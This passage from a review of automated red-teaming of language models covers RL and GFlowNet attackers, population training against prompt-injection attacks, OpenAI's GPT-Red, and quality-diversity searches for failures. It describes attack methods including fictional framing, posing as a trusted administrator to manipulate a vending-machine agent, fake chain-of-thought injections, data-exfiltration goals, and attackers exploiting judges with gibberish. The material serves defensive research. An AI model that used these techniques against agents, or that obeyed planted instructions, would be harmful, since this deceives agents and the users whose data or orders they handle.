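| Rounds of adjustment | Share using fiction | Share using authority | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 53.5% |
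| 5 | 77% | 23% | 57.0% |
| 10 | 92% | 8% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% | 59.9% |

The attacker has almost stopped using authority, which raises its success rate by about six percentage points. Its reward goes up as a result, even if authority was the only way to expose a second failure mode.

A strategy can also take over because it starts out more common. If both strategies succeed equally often, the reward favours neither on average, but a few unlucky rounds could still eliminate the rarer one. The attacker gets more practice with the common strategy and may become better at it, which would then give that strategy the advantage shown in the table.

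### Rewarding difference

One remedy is to reward attacks less when they resemble what the attacker already does. In the two-strategy example, suppose the reward is the success rate minus 0.4 times the strategy's current share. Fiction then stops growing at about 66% of attacks, where both strategies earn the same reward of about 0.335. Authority stays in use because its reward rises as its share falls.

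Curiosity rewards are a version of this idea. The attacker keeps a store of attacks and receives extra reward for variety among them. Alex Beutel and colleagues proposed a related method in 2024. It gives the attacker generated goals, which can keep the targeted failures varied, and rewards attacks that differ from past attempts, which encourages different ways of reaching each goal.

Such rewards depend on how the system measures difference. If it compares embeddings, an attacker may be able to earn the extra reward by changing the topic or wording without changing the strategy. The AdvGRPO paper therefore suggests rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, but does not test this.

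### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change the attacker's goal. Instead of trying to maximise its reward, the attacker tries to produce each prompt *y* with a probability proportional to that prompt's reward:

π(*y*) = R(*y*) / Z

R(*y*) is the reward, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If fiction and authority were the only two possible prompts, with rewards of 0.60 and 0.47, the attacker would use them 56% and 44% of the time, so fiction's small advantage would no longer grow into near-total dominance.

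The difficulty is that nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so an ordinary GFlowNet has to estimate Z as it learns. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, say that poor estimates make training unstable and can themselves cause mode collapse. Their method avoids Z by comparing pairs of prompts. For each pair, it tries to reduce this error:

[log(π(*y*₁) / π(*y*₂)) − log(R(*y*₁) / R(*y*₂))]²

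The error is zero when the probability ratio equals the reward ratio. If the attacker used fiction 92% of the time and authority 8%, the probability ratio would be 11.5 but the reward ratio would be 1.28. Training would then make authority more common again.

Kwon and colleagues added two filters for unreliable rewards. One skips pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise. The other gives no reward to prompts that contain very improbable text, because their judge sometimes gave gibberish a moderate harmfulness score.

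They tested several methods on a small defender with 1.5 billion parameters. For each method, they sampled 1,024 attacks, grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity and counted the groups.

| Method | Share of attacks that succeeded | Groups of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a curiosity reward | 36.8% | 4 |
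| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Stable-GFlowNet found far more groups with almost no loss of success. The curiosity reward lowered success without adding much variety. But Kwon and colleagues ran all these methods themselves, and the curiosity reward might have worked better with a different setting.

Much of the improvement came from changing the reward. An ordinary GFlowNet with a common penalty for diverging from the original model found 14 groups. Replacing that penalty with the filter for improbable text raised the number to 67. Switching to pairwise comparisons raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121. These figures come from separate tests, so they differ slightly from the table. Without any protection against gibberish, neither kind of GFlowNet found any successful attacks.

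A GFlowNet spreads its attacks over individual prompts, so if fictional framing has 100 times as many equally successful wordings as appeals to authority, even a perfect GFlowNet will use fictional framing 100 times as often. The groups may also greatly outnumber the failure modes, as the filled cells of an archive may.

Kwon and colleagues also trained the defender to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, then sampled from Stable-GFlowNet again. The attacks' success rate fell from 92.6% to 0.75%, and the number of groups fell from 134 to about 7. Many of the original groups may have shared a few weaknesses that this training fixed, or the defender may have learned to refuse more requests in general. A related method, *Active Attacks* (Yun and colleagues, 2025), trains GFlowNet attackers in several stages.

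## Does a varied population of opponents prevent collapse?

The language-model experiments described so far usually trained one attacker against one defender. Advocates of leagues could fairly object that this does not test their proposal, which calls for many opponents, past and present. A few groups have now trained language models against populations of opponents, starting with a small academic project in 2023. By 2026, OpenAI was doing so with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model.

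### The Red Team Game

Ma and colleagues call their model of the contest the Red Team Game and their program for solving it GRTS. The program uses PSRO, which in each iteration trains new players against weighted mixtures of stored opponents. It applies this method to conversations with three rounds of messages, where the first attack comes from a dataset written by people and the attacker writes the other two.

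A new attacker also earns a bonus for differing from the stored ones:

attacker's objective = harm in the replies it draws + τ × variety of the population once it joins

GRTS measures variety by adding up the distances between numerical summaries of what the attackers write, and τ sets how much the search rewards that variety. Ma and colleagues prove that the process approaches a Nash equilibrium, but the proof requires τ to shrink to zero, so the guarantee applies to a search that gradually stops rewarding variety.

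Ma and colleagues trained their own judge, which had 3 billion parameters, as did each attacker and defender. They tracked exploitability, the total that the two sides could gain by switching to their best responses. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. The share of human-written opening messages that drew a harmful reply fell from 52% to 1%, and the success rate of attacks in the later rounds ended at about 10%.

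Ma and colleagues then tested two of the stored attackers on eight public models that had not been used in training. They compared these attackers with one trained against a single fixed defender. The table gives the share of each model's replies that the judge scored as harmful, for four of the eight models.

| Target | Human-written first message | Third message, attacker trained on one fixed defender | Third message, GRTS attacker from iteration 12 |
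|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 40% | 19% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 1% | 3% | 13% |

In the third round, the attacker from iteration 12 beat the comparison attacker on all eight models, but the one from iteration 5 beat it on only three. So a population can contain a strong attacker even if most of its members are not strong.

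The attackers in the population also specialised to some extent. An automatic classifier put 47% of one attacker's prompts in its main hate category, compared with 4% of another's. The second attacker wrote far more about violence. Within a single iteration, the GRTS attacker's prompts overlapped less in wording than those of attackers trained against a fixed defender.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the population prevented collapse. Ma and colleagues credit both the changing opponents and the variety bonus, and their comparison does not separate the two. They measured variety within an attacker's output by overlapping word sequences, and that kind of measure barely changed in Tava's runs while the attacks became more alike in meaning. Some of their sample attacks also end in strings of meaningless symbols, which suggests that the attacker was partly exploiting the judge.

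Their evidence that red teaming has the spinning-top shape is the changing spread of payoffs, which is indirect. A more direct test would be to look for cycles. The smallest cycle between attackers and defenders has two of each, where the first attacker beats only the first defender and the second attacker beats only the second. When Ma and colleagues played attackers and defenders from different iterations against one another, later attackers generally succeeded more often and later defenders failed less often, which looks more like a simple ranking than a set of cycles.

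### Training agents against past attackers

Later work on populations has focused on prompt injection. An AI agent reads emails, web pages and files while it works, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. If the agent obeys, it may leak a password or delete a folder. Prompt injection suits a tournament because a program can often check whether the password left the system.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, which trains a web-browsing agent and an attacker together. The agent has invented personal details, and the attacker adds text to the pages it visits. If the agent leaks any of the details, the attacker scores 1 and the agent scores −1. If the agent finishes its task, the scores are reversed. If it neither leaks nor finishes, both score −1, so the agent can't win by doing nothing.

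The agent trains against attackers drawn with equal probability from all earlier versions, so it does not forget old defences. The attacker faces only the newest agent, because attacks that work only on outdated agents are of little use. The table compares agents built on Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters.

| Agent | Average leak rate against four attackers | Leak rate against the strongest attacker | Attack success on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark |
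|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19% | 55% | 6.3% |
| Trained against the latest attacker only | 15% | 41% | 6.6% |
| Trained against all earlier attackers | 12% | 34% | 5.4% |

The population-trained agent had an advantage against the strongest attacker because both came from the same run. But it also did better against the attacker from the rival run, leaking in 6% of episodes, compared with 10% for the agent trained in that run. Training against past opponents therefore seems to have helped, though the gain was modest and a third of the strongest attacks still worked.

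*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) stored past players on both sides. Its attacker could also plant several injections during one task and revise each after seeing how the agent reacted to the last. Co-training reduced attack success from 41.3% to 28.1% without past opponents and to 25.8% with them. Zhang and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times, which does not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

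In a final stage, Zhang and colleagues ran stored attackers against two larger models, kept the conversations in which those models resisted and completed the task, and trained the defender to imitate them. This lowered the attackers' success rate to 0.2%. A separate experiment measured how much the source of the attacks mattered, keeping the larger models and the amount of data the same throughout.

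| Starting point of the defender | Imitated responses to fixed attacks | Imitated responses to the stored attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Model already co-trained with past opponents | 9.0% | 0.25% |

The stored attackers were more valuable as a source of training examples than the small gain from past opponents suggests. But they were compared with fixed attacks, so we can't tell whether several stored attackers were better than one good one.

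When four stored attackers each had two tries at every task, at least one try succeeded on 5.0% of tasks, compared with 0.25% for a single try. Zhang and colleagues also resumed training an attacker against the finished defender, and its success rate peaked at 0.59%. KataGo's defences did much worse against retrained adversaries. However, Zhang and colleagues' attacker had already trained alongside earlier versions of the defender, and both sides shared the same base model. They acknowledge that attackers built on other models might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

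In *CoDeL* (2026), the attack population changes whenever the defender does. Each update to the defender makes some attacks ineffective, and a search program looks for combinations of method and wording that still work. The search also favours attacks that the defender detects too late.

### How GPT-Red trains

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the internal attacker that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6, its mid-2026 production model. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning of recent GPT-5 models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published run of its kind for safety.

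The threat model, which states what an attacker may see and do, is meant to resemble a realistic attack. GPT-Red may change a single tool result, such as one search result, or a few unprotected files, but not protected files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace, and it may query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it also sees everything the defender did in response, and often the probability the defender assigned to each word fragment. Most real attackers would have less information than that.

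Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The program picks an environment, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tests them on the defender, revises them and submits one. The test runs do not count towards the result.
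4. The program checks that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. It inserts a valid attack into the defender's task and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. It scores both sides. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The testing in step 3 makes a large difference. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack after each test worked better than making the same number of independent tries, and the gap grew with the number of tries. GPT-Red also learned to write programs that tested many variants at once.

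The validity check in step 4 combines ordinary code with language models. It may require an attack to keep the format of the tool result it replaces, or to stay under a set length. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red to get harmful answers in ordinary chats, where a second language model scores each reply by how close it comes to the most harmful answer possible. In these chats, the check rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a translation, since the defender would add nothing new. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

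These checks did not remove every loophole. In one of the smaller experiments, a defender was told to avoid symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities, so even when a program can check the rules, some failures may result from ambiguous rules rather than a flaw in the defender.

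### One defender or nine

In preliminary experiments with one defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. They give no figures, but this finding agrees with the results from smaller models. They also found that attackers trained without a learning defender were more likely to collapse, and that their attacks worked mainly on the model they had trained against.

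Their remedy was to use many defenders, preferably ones that resist different kinds of attack. An invented example shows why this could work and when it would not. Each figure is the chance that an attack succeeds.

| Attack | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 33% |
| Trick B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 33% |
| Trick C | 10% | 10% | 80% | 33% |
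| All-purpose trick | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An attacker that faces only Defender 1 will settle on trick A. If it faces all three defenders but can't tell them apart, it will settle on the all-purpose trick, so adding defenders only changes which trick it collapses onto. If it can test each defender first, it will learn to use A, B and C where they work, and succeed 80% of the time. The varied population therefore prevents collapse here only if the attacker can test the defenders. The all-purpose trick must also succeed less often than the specialized ones. If it worked 85% of the time on every defender, the attacker would have no reason to use anything else.

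Even in the favourable case, rewarding only success supports just one trick per defender, because the most successful trick tends to displace the others. Different goals and environments can add variety as different defenders do, and GPT-Red trained on a wide range of both.

Wallace and colleagues tested for specialised attacks by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks it had found against each defender on the other eight. Many of the attacks failed to transfer, which Wallace and colleagues take as evidence that the attacker had adapted its strategy to each opponent.

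Differences in the defenders' strength could produce part of the same pattern. In the Rainbow Teaming experiments, prompts developed against Mistral almost never worked on the better-defended Llama 2, whatever strategy they used. Ruling this out would require pairs of defenders where attacks developed against either one fail on the other. Such pairs still wouldn't show how many strategies the attacker had for any one defender.

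Another test, by Wallace and colleagues, checked for forgetting by playing attackers and defenders from different points in one training run against each other. The attackers tried to override a model's higher-priority instructions. Later attackers did better against defenders from every stage, with few exceptions, and early attackers did poorly. This is evidence against cycling, since an attacker that kept switching between two tricks would lose its ability to beat some of the earlier defenders. It does not rule out collapse, since the Go adversaries also improved while they kept attacking rings.

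The attacker's success rate also rose and fell during training, as it found a strategy that worked, the defender adapted, and the attacker moved on to another. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks came later. These included "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the planted text resembles the defender's own private reasoning, so the defender treats the attacker's instructions as conclusions it has already reached. At least during this run, removing an old exploit seems to have pushed the attacker towards new ones.

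### The comparison with human red-teamers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers using scenarios from the 2025 Indirect Prompt Injection Challenge, a large public competition in which people attacked AI agents. Each scenario specified the agent's task and the attacker's goal. Wallace and colleagues replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red. The defender was GPT-5.1, as in the original competition. According to OpenAI's blog post *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

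Training against a population accounts for only part of this lead. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still.

Because the scenarios and goals were fixed, the comparison measured how well each side could make a given attack work. It could not measure who would think of a new kind of attack or a new way for an agent to fail. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

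GPT-Red also worked outside the competition, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes requests over a messaging service. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three with a familiar tactic, posing as a trusted administrator.

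GPT-Red and the ordinary GPT-5.5 both attempted ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. They progressed through the easy tasks at a similar pace, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding working attacks on the harder ones.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

GPT-5.6 was the first model OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT-Red itself. OpenAI had used weaker versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3, according to the blog post.

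| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's attempts to override instructions directly in a chat | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Stored attacks that people wrote for the competition | None succeeded, after a person corrected one scoring error |
| Attacks, datasets and one whole field of work kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

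For part of the last test, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held one dataset from each field, and everything to do with coding agents, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted most of this held-out material but failed between 11% and nearly half of the time, depending on the set. Some of those failures may be scoring errors, since Wallace and colleagues say mistakes in the data kept every model from reaching 100% on some tests.

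GPT-Red could revise its attacks against GPT-5.6, so its success rates below 4% are more informative than results from replaying stored attacks. But GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so the test did not show what an attacker could learn by training against the new model. KataGo's developers also stopped the original adversary, but it succeeded again after further training. GPT-Red's very low success rate therefore shows that one attacker had few attacks left that worked in these settings. Additional safeguards in products would make attacks harder still.

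OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests. It describes the process as a flywheel, in which more robust models give the next attacker better practice, and that attacker then helps train the next model. So far, people have had to build the new model and add environments in each cycle. Wallace and colleagues plan to add more images, longer conversations and attempts to get harmful answers, because GPT-Red had less training on these.

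### Measured variety and variety by inspection

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's attacks are highly diverse even within a single environment, but they base this on reading the attacks and publish only examples, with no count of strategies. The examples show that GPT-Red uses more than one strategy, but not how often it uses each or whether variety rose or fell during the main run.

The evidence from the other systems is also limited. CoER's attackers changed their wording from turn to turn, but the support for this is a set of plots that position attacks by meaning. ARLAS measured the average embedding distance between attacks, which rose during training. But this average pools the attacks of every attacker up to that point, so it can rise even if each attacker has collapsed completely. Suppose each attacker repeats a single attack, different from every other attacker's, and any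 two different attacks are at distance 1. The pooled average is then 0 for one attacker, 0.5 for two and 0.75 for four.

Variety between attackers can still be useful when each one has collapsed to a single trick. A defender can learn more from four collapsed attackers with different tricks than from four that share one, and storing them preserves the difference. This variety supports the claim that a population as a whole can stay varied, but not the stronger claim that each attacker stays varied because its opponents do.

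*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) instead counts how many techniques, from a list of 34 ways to construct an injection, are used in at least one successful attack. Changing an attack's wording or adding irrelevant text does not raise the count. A language model labels the successful attacks from every system in the same way, so the counts are comparable, though its labels can be wrong.

Their own attacker, AutoPI, is not trained and has no population of opponents. For each scenario, it goes through the list, writes an attack for each entry and revises the attacks that fail. The table compares it with a version that keeps improving one attack known to be strong. Both had up to 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model.

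| Strategy | Scenarios with at least one success | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the whole list, then revise | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| Keep improving one strong attack | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |

Three rival attackers, including one trained through reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models, each covered at most 22 techniques. Damianakis and Psounis also cite ASPIRE, a system in which a search that only exploited what worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% but found 81. Assigning known techniques directly may therefore cover them better than relying on varied opponents to elicit them.

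### Work at Google and Anthropic

Google also tries to reward variety directly. According to Damianakis and Psounis, its red-teaming system for Gemini 4 is rewarded for new ways of manipulating the model, not for new wordings, but Google has not published the list or number of strategies the system covers.

An adaptive attacker can miss effective attacks, as a result from Google shows. With 150 attempts per scenario, an attacker free to choose any technique failed to break Gemini 3.8 Flash in 60% of scenarios. When restricted to a single technique, in which planted text imitates the structure of a conversation, the attacker failed in only 36%. The free attacker could have used the same technique and done at least as well, so it must have used its attempts on weaker ones. Testing only with the free attacker would have made the model look considerably safer than it was.

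Narrow training data can also create new weaknesses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that after the model was trained to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted into the chat. In a study cited by Damianakis and Psounis, researchers added machine-generated attacks to a defender's training data, but the attacks clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An attacker's collapse can therefore leave failures undiscovered and may also make a defender that learns from its attacks worse at resisting others.

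### What outsiders have found

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, so outsiders can test the models it helped to train but not the attacker itself. The reinforcement-learning attacker in AutoPI's comparison was trained against commercial models up to GPT-5.6 Terra. Damianakis and Psounis tested it, AutoPI and two other attackers on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

AutoPI broke six of the 97 scenarios, or 6.2%, and two of its rivals broke five each. The third rival faced only 57 of them and broke four. The benchmark's original fixed attack had already broken four. Adaptive attackers added very little against this model, which may mean that few weaknesses of these kinds remained or that all four attackers had the same limits.

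People were still finding weaknesses in many models in public competitions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a recent large contest in which agents from different developers remained vulnerable to indirect injection. Attacks often failed to transfer between open models and the most advanced commercial ones, so an attacker that practices only against open models might be poorly prepared to attack a commercial one.

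Researchers outside OpenAI have also discovered at least one new kind of attack without a tournament on OpenAI's scale. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that its automated red teaming had uncovered a new class of injections against its web browser agent. The company later credited an early version of GPT-Red with discovering the fake chain-of-thought attack, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an academic group found it independently at about the same time. The group was studying how models confuse the sources of the text they read.

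AutoPI's findings against Qwen3.6-35B were less novel. It succeeded with a fictional frame and with a switch to another language. Neither had worked for any of the three rival attackers, but both were already on the list that Damianakis and Psounis had given it.

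## Can search find kinds of failure that nobody named in advance?

AutoPI covered 31 of the 34 techniques on its list, and more searching could not have raised that count above 34. Rainbow Teaming's 100-cell grid has a similar limit, because its designers named every cell before the search began.

Researchers have tried several ways around this, which produce different kinds of variety. Suppose a defender gives dangerous advice to anyone who claims to be a nurse. Rephrasing the claim changes only the wording, while asking through a fictional story changes the attack method. Both attacks might still work for the same reason, such as that the defender accepts whatever purpose the user gives. Lying about what it has done would be a different kind of failure.

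### Filling the list more thoroughly

The simplest change is to keep more than one prompt in each cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) had the attacker write a batch of candidates at each step and discarded those with similar wording. A judge then estimated the probability that each prompt's answer was unsafe. The program stored every prompt that scored above 0.6, without deleting the old ones.

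After 1,000 iterations against Ministral 8B, Dang and colleagues' archive held an average of 10,418 prompts, or about 100 per cell, while Rainbow Teaming's held 100. Both methods had a diversity score of about 0.84. This score measures how little the prompts overlap in single words, so it describes wording. Because it is slow to compute, Dang and colleagues calculated it for a version that kept only the best prompt in each cell, so it doesn't show whether the other 10,000 or so prompts added anything new. They also acknowledge that people still have to define the archive's categories.

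*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* trains several attackers and makes each responsible for some of the attack styles. At each step, the program asks an attacker for a particular risk category and style, and judges estimate the three probabilities in its reward:

reward = P(requested category) × P(requested style) × P(unsafe answer)

Suppose two attacks both have a 0.9 probability of being in the right category. The first almost always succeeds (0.95) but probably isn't in the requested style (0.1), so it earns about 0.09. The second succeeds only half the time (0.5) but probably is in the requested style (0.8), so it earns 0.36.

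The attackers also practise on past attacks stored in a replay buffer, which has a separate section for each cell so that common attacks cannot push out rare ones. At intervals, the program reassigns the styles according to which ones each attacker produces most. In smaller tests, coverage of the grid was lower without the reward for matching the request, and lower still without the divided buffer. The table gives the coverage in the main tests.

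| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| GFlowNet | 81% | 75% | 79% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 97% | 99% | 97% |

Some of the covered cells may hold prompts that rarely work. The same judges supplied the rewards and labelled the results, so the attackers may partly have learned to satisfy those judges. Even if the figures are accurate, the variety is among topics and attack methods that were named in advance. The reward discourages unlisted methods, because an attack that matches no requested style receives little reward however well it works.

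### Redrawing the boundaries

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) replaced named styles with continuous scales. They had a language model rate each prompt from 0 to 1 on how indirect it was and how much authority its writer claimed. They divided each scale into 25 bins, which gave 625 cells, and used MAP-Elites to fill the cells. Two judge models scored the answers for ten kinds of harm. A cell counted as failing if its highest harm score was above 0.5.

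| Defender | Cells filled | Failing cells | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 394 | 370 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The maps show where each model is weak, which a single success rate would not. Llama failed almost everywhere, while GPT-OSS-20B failed mostly on direct requests with low to moderate authority and on prompts with the strongest claims of authority. With the same budget of 15,000 queries, PAIR found fewer failing cells in both models (291 and 73).

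But neighbouring cells can differ by as little as 0.04 in a language model's rating of how indirect a prompt is. Munshi and colleagues call the 370 failing cells distinct niches, yet they also describe Llama's whole map as one "attraction basin", a region where different prompts lead to similar failures, which suggests that Llama may have one large weakness. GPT-5 mini's count of zero failures depends on the cut-off, because its scores averaged 0.47 and its highest was exactly at the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.45 would have classed much of its map as failures.

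A search can also group prompts by their text instead of using preset categories. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* compares two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and the other on a model's judgment of whether two prompts imply each other. It pairs each measure with two grouping rules. The first builds each group around its most successful prompt. The second links any prompts that are similar enough, so a chain of small steps can join two unrelated prompts. The four combinations produced very different numbers of groups from the same 3,139 prompts.

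| Measure of similarity | Groups built around the best prompt | Groups built by linking neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 356 | 167 |
| Mutual implication | 463 | 10 |

The version with 10 groups put 96% of its grouped prompts into a single group that mixed many topics. The researchers found that 81% of its grouped prompts were off-topic, compared with 1.7% for embeddings with the same linking rule. The count of "kinds" can range from 10 to 463 for the same prompts, so it is a poor measure of how many weaknesses the defender has.

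They then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run. The 50 highest-scoring prompts became more alike in every version. The number of groups also predicted success poorly, since runs that ended with a median of two groups scored as well as runs that ended with 55. Embeddings with linked neighbours kept strong prompts spread over many topics. However, the study grouped prompts without using the defender's responses and scored the answers for only one kind of harm, so the variety it preserved was mainly in subject and wording.

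### Different models, different weak spots

Mitra varied the attack method more directly. Each candidate in the 2026 study combined one or two persuasion strategies, a persona and a way of disguising the text, and a program turned the combination into a prompt. This structure makes the results easy to read and compare across models.

GPT-4o-mini was weakest against attacks that combined disguised text with a hypothetical scenario or an imitation of a longer conversation. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused appeals to authority but complied with some disguised direct requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ambiguous answers to every strategy, and these all received the same score, so the search could not favor attacks that were closer to working. Disguising the text usually worked better with another strategy than on its own. The search therefore found effective combinations that nobody had listed, using techniques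 that people had supplied.

Every attack contained the same vague placeholder request, so the defender could fail in only one way, by appearing to comply. Mitra checked 50 replies by hand and estimated that the automatic judge was wrong about 12% of the time, so differences between individual cells are uncertain.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tests more directly whether an unrestricted search finds new kinds of failure. The researchers already knew six families of rewording that could make a language model get exam questions wrong. They had a generator reword 241 questions that the model had answered correctly, without telling the generator to use those families. A score based on the model's internal states helped them find rewordings that caused mistakes. But they found no new family of rewordings that they could reuse on other questions, so none of the failures was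 clearly of a new kind.

Another option is to create the categories after finding the failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search that tests models on questions with checkable answers and then groups the mistakes into failure modes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a system that writes a list of failure types from records of what an AI system did. The list can include labels that nobody chose beforehand, but it always covers the same three areas: the whole system, individual roles and the subject matter. The researchers avoid saying they "infer" the list, because they don't think one true list exists.

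### Robots that fail in unfamiliar rooms

A search needs named categories less when failure is easy to recognise whatever caused it, as when a robot fails to pick up the right bowl. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated scenes in which robots fail. The robots' models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

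The method, Q-DEG, keeps the instruction fixed and changes 25 numbers that set some colours and the positions of the objects, camera and light. If a change would make the instruction false, such as moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, the program moves the objects back. The robot tries each scene four times. A scene scores zero if every attempt fails, which keeps the search on problems that are hard but possible, as in POET.

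Q-DEG's descriptor comes from the robot model. At the start of each attempt, the program records the activity in the model's last layer before it chooses a movement. It then compresses this activity into two numbers, which determine the scene's cell on a 100-by-100 grid. Two scenes can therefore count as different because the model processes them differently, even if nobody has named the difference.

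Q-DEG's scenes were more varied, as measured by a separate image model, than those from a search that only maximised failure. On π0.5, one of the three robot models tested, Q-DEG also found more scenes that the robot handled only some of the time. Zhao and colleagues then retrained each model on its own successful attempts. The table shows average success over the ordinary tasks and three sets of difficult scenes kept out of training, one from each search method.

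| Robot model | Before retraining | Retrained on random scenes | Retrained on scenes from the failure-only search | Retrained on Q-DEG's scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52% | 49% | 46% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61% | 70% | 65% | 79% |
| π0.5 | 67% | 69% | 79% | 81% |

The team also tested versions of π0.5 on a physical robot arm. In one task, the version without this retraining often reached for the same empty spot near the bowl. Zhao and colleagues think it had overfitted to spatial patterns in its training data. This plausible explanation came from people looking at where the gripper stopped, not from the archive.

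People also chose the 25 numbers that the search could change. Slipperiness wasn't one of them, so the search couldn't find a failure caused by a slippery bowl. Its two-number summary of the model's internal activity kept only about half of the variation, which could hide some differences between scenes. Zhao and colleagues mention a related method, Q-DIG, which varies the instruction instead and looks for wordings that describe the task accurately but still make the robot fail.

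### A model that invents the tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let a program choose the task as well. One language model, the "scientist", invents tests for another, the "subject", in a loop:

1. The scientist sees a random selection of tasks from an archive, which begins with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It writes a new family of tasks as a program, including the instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty.
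3. It compares the new tasks with the most similar ones in the archive and discards them if they aren't interestingly new, much as Quality-Diversity Self-Play does with game-playing programs.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The system records a consistent success as a capability and a consistent failure as a failure mode.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups. By the end, about 20% of the proposed tasks still counted as new. That is encouraging, but the total includes tasks that GPT-4o solved, and GPT-4o itself classified which tasks were new. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scientist and GPT-4o still the subject, the system collected 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. The totals depend heavily on which model generates the tasks.

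Some of the failures the scientist found, without being told to look for them, were surprisingly simple. When asked to reverse the words in a sentence, capitalise them and replace one of them, GPT-4o reversed and capitalised the words but did not replace any. It also got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong, and used animal names in a cipher that was supposed to use colours.

Lu and colleagues also surveyed people, who considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scores, except on very difficult tasks. The automatic judge was slightly too generous, so it may have missed some failures. Participants judged whether each task made sense and whether the answer was correct, but not whether a failure was new.

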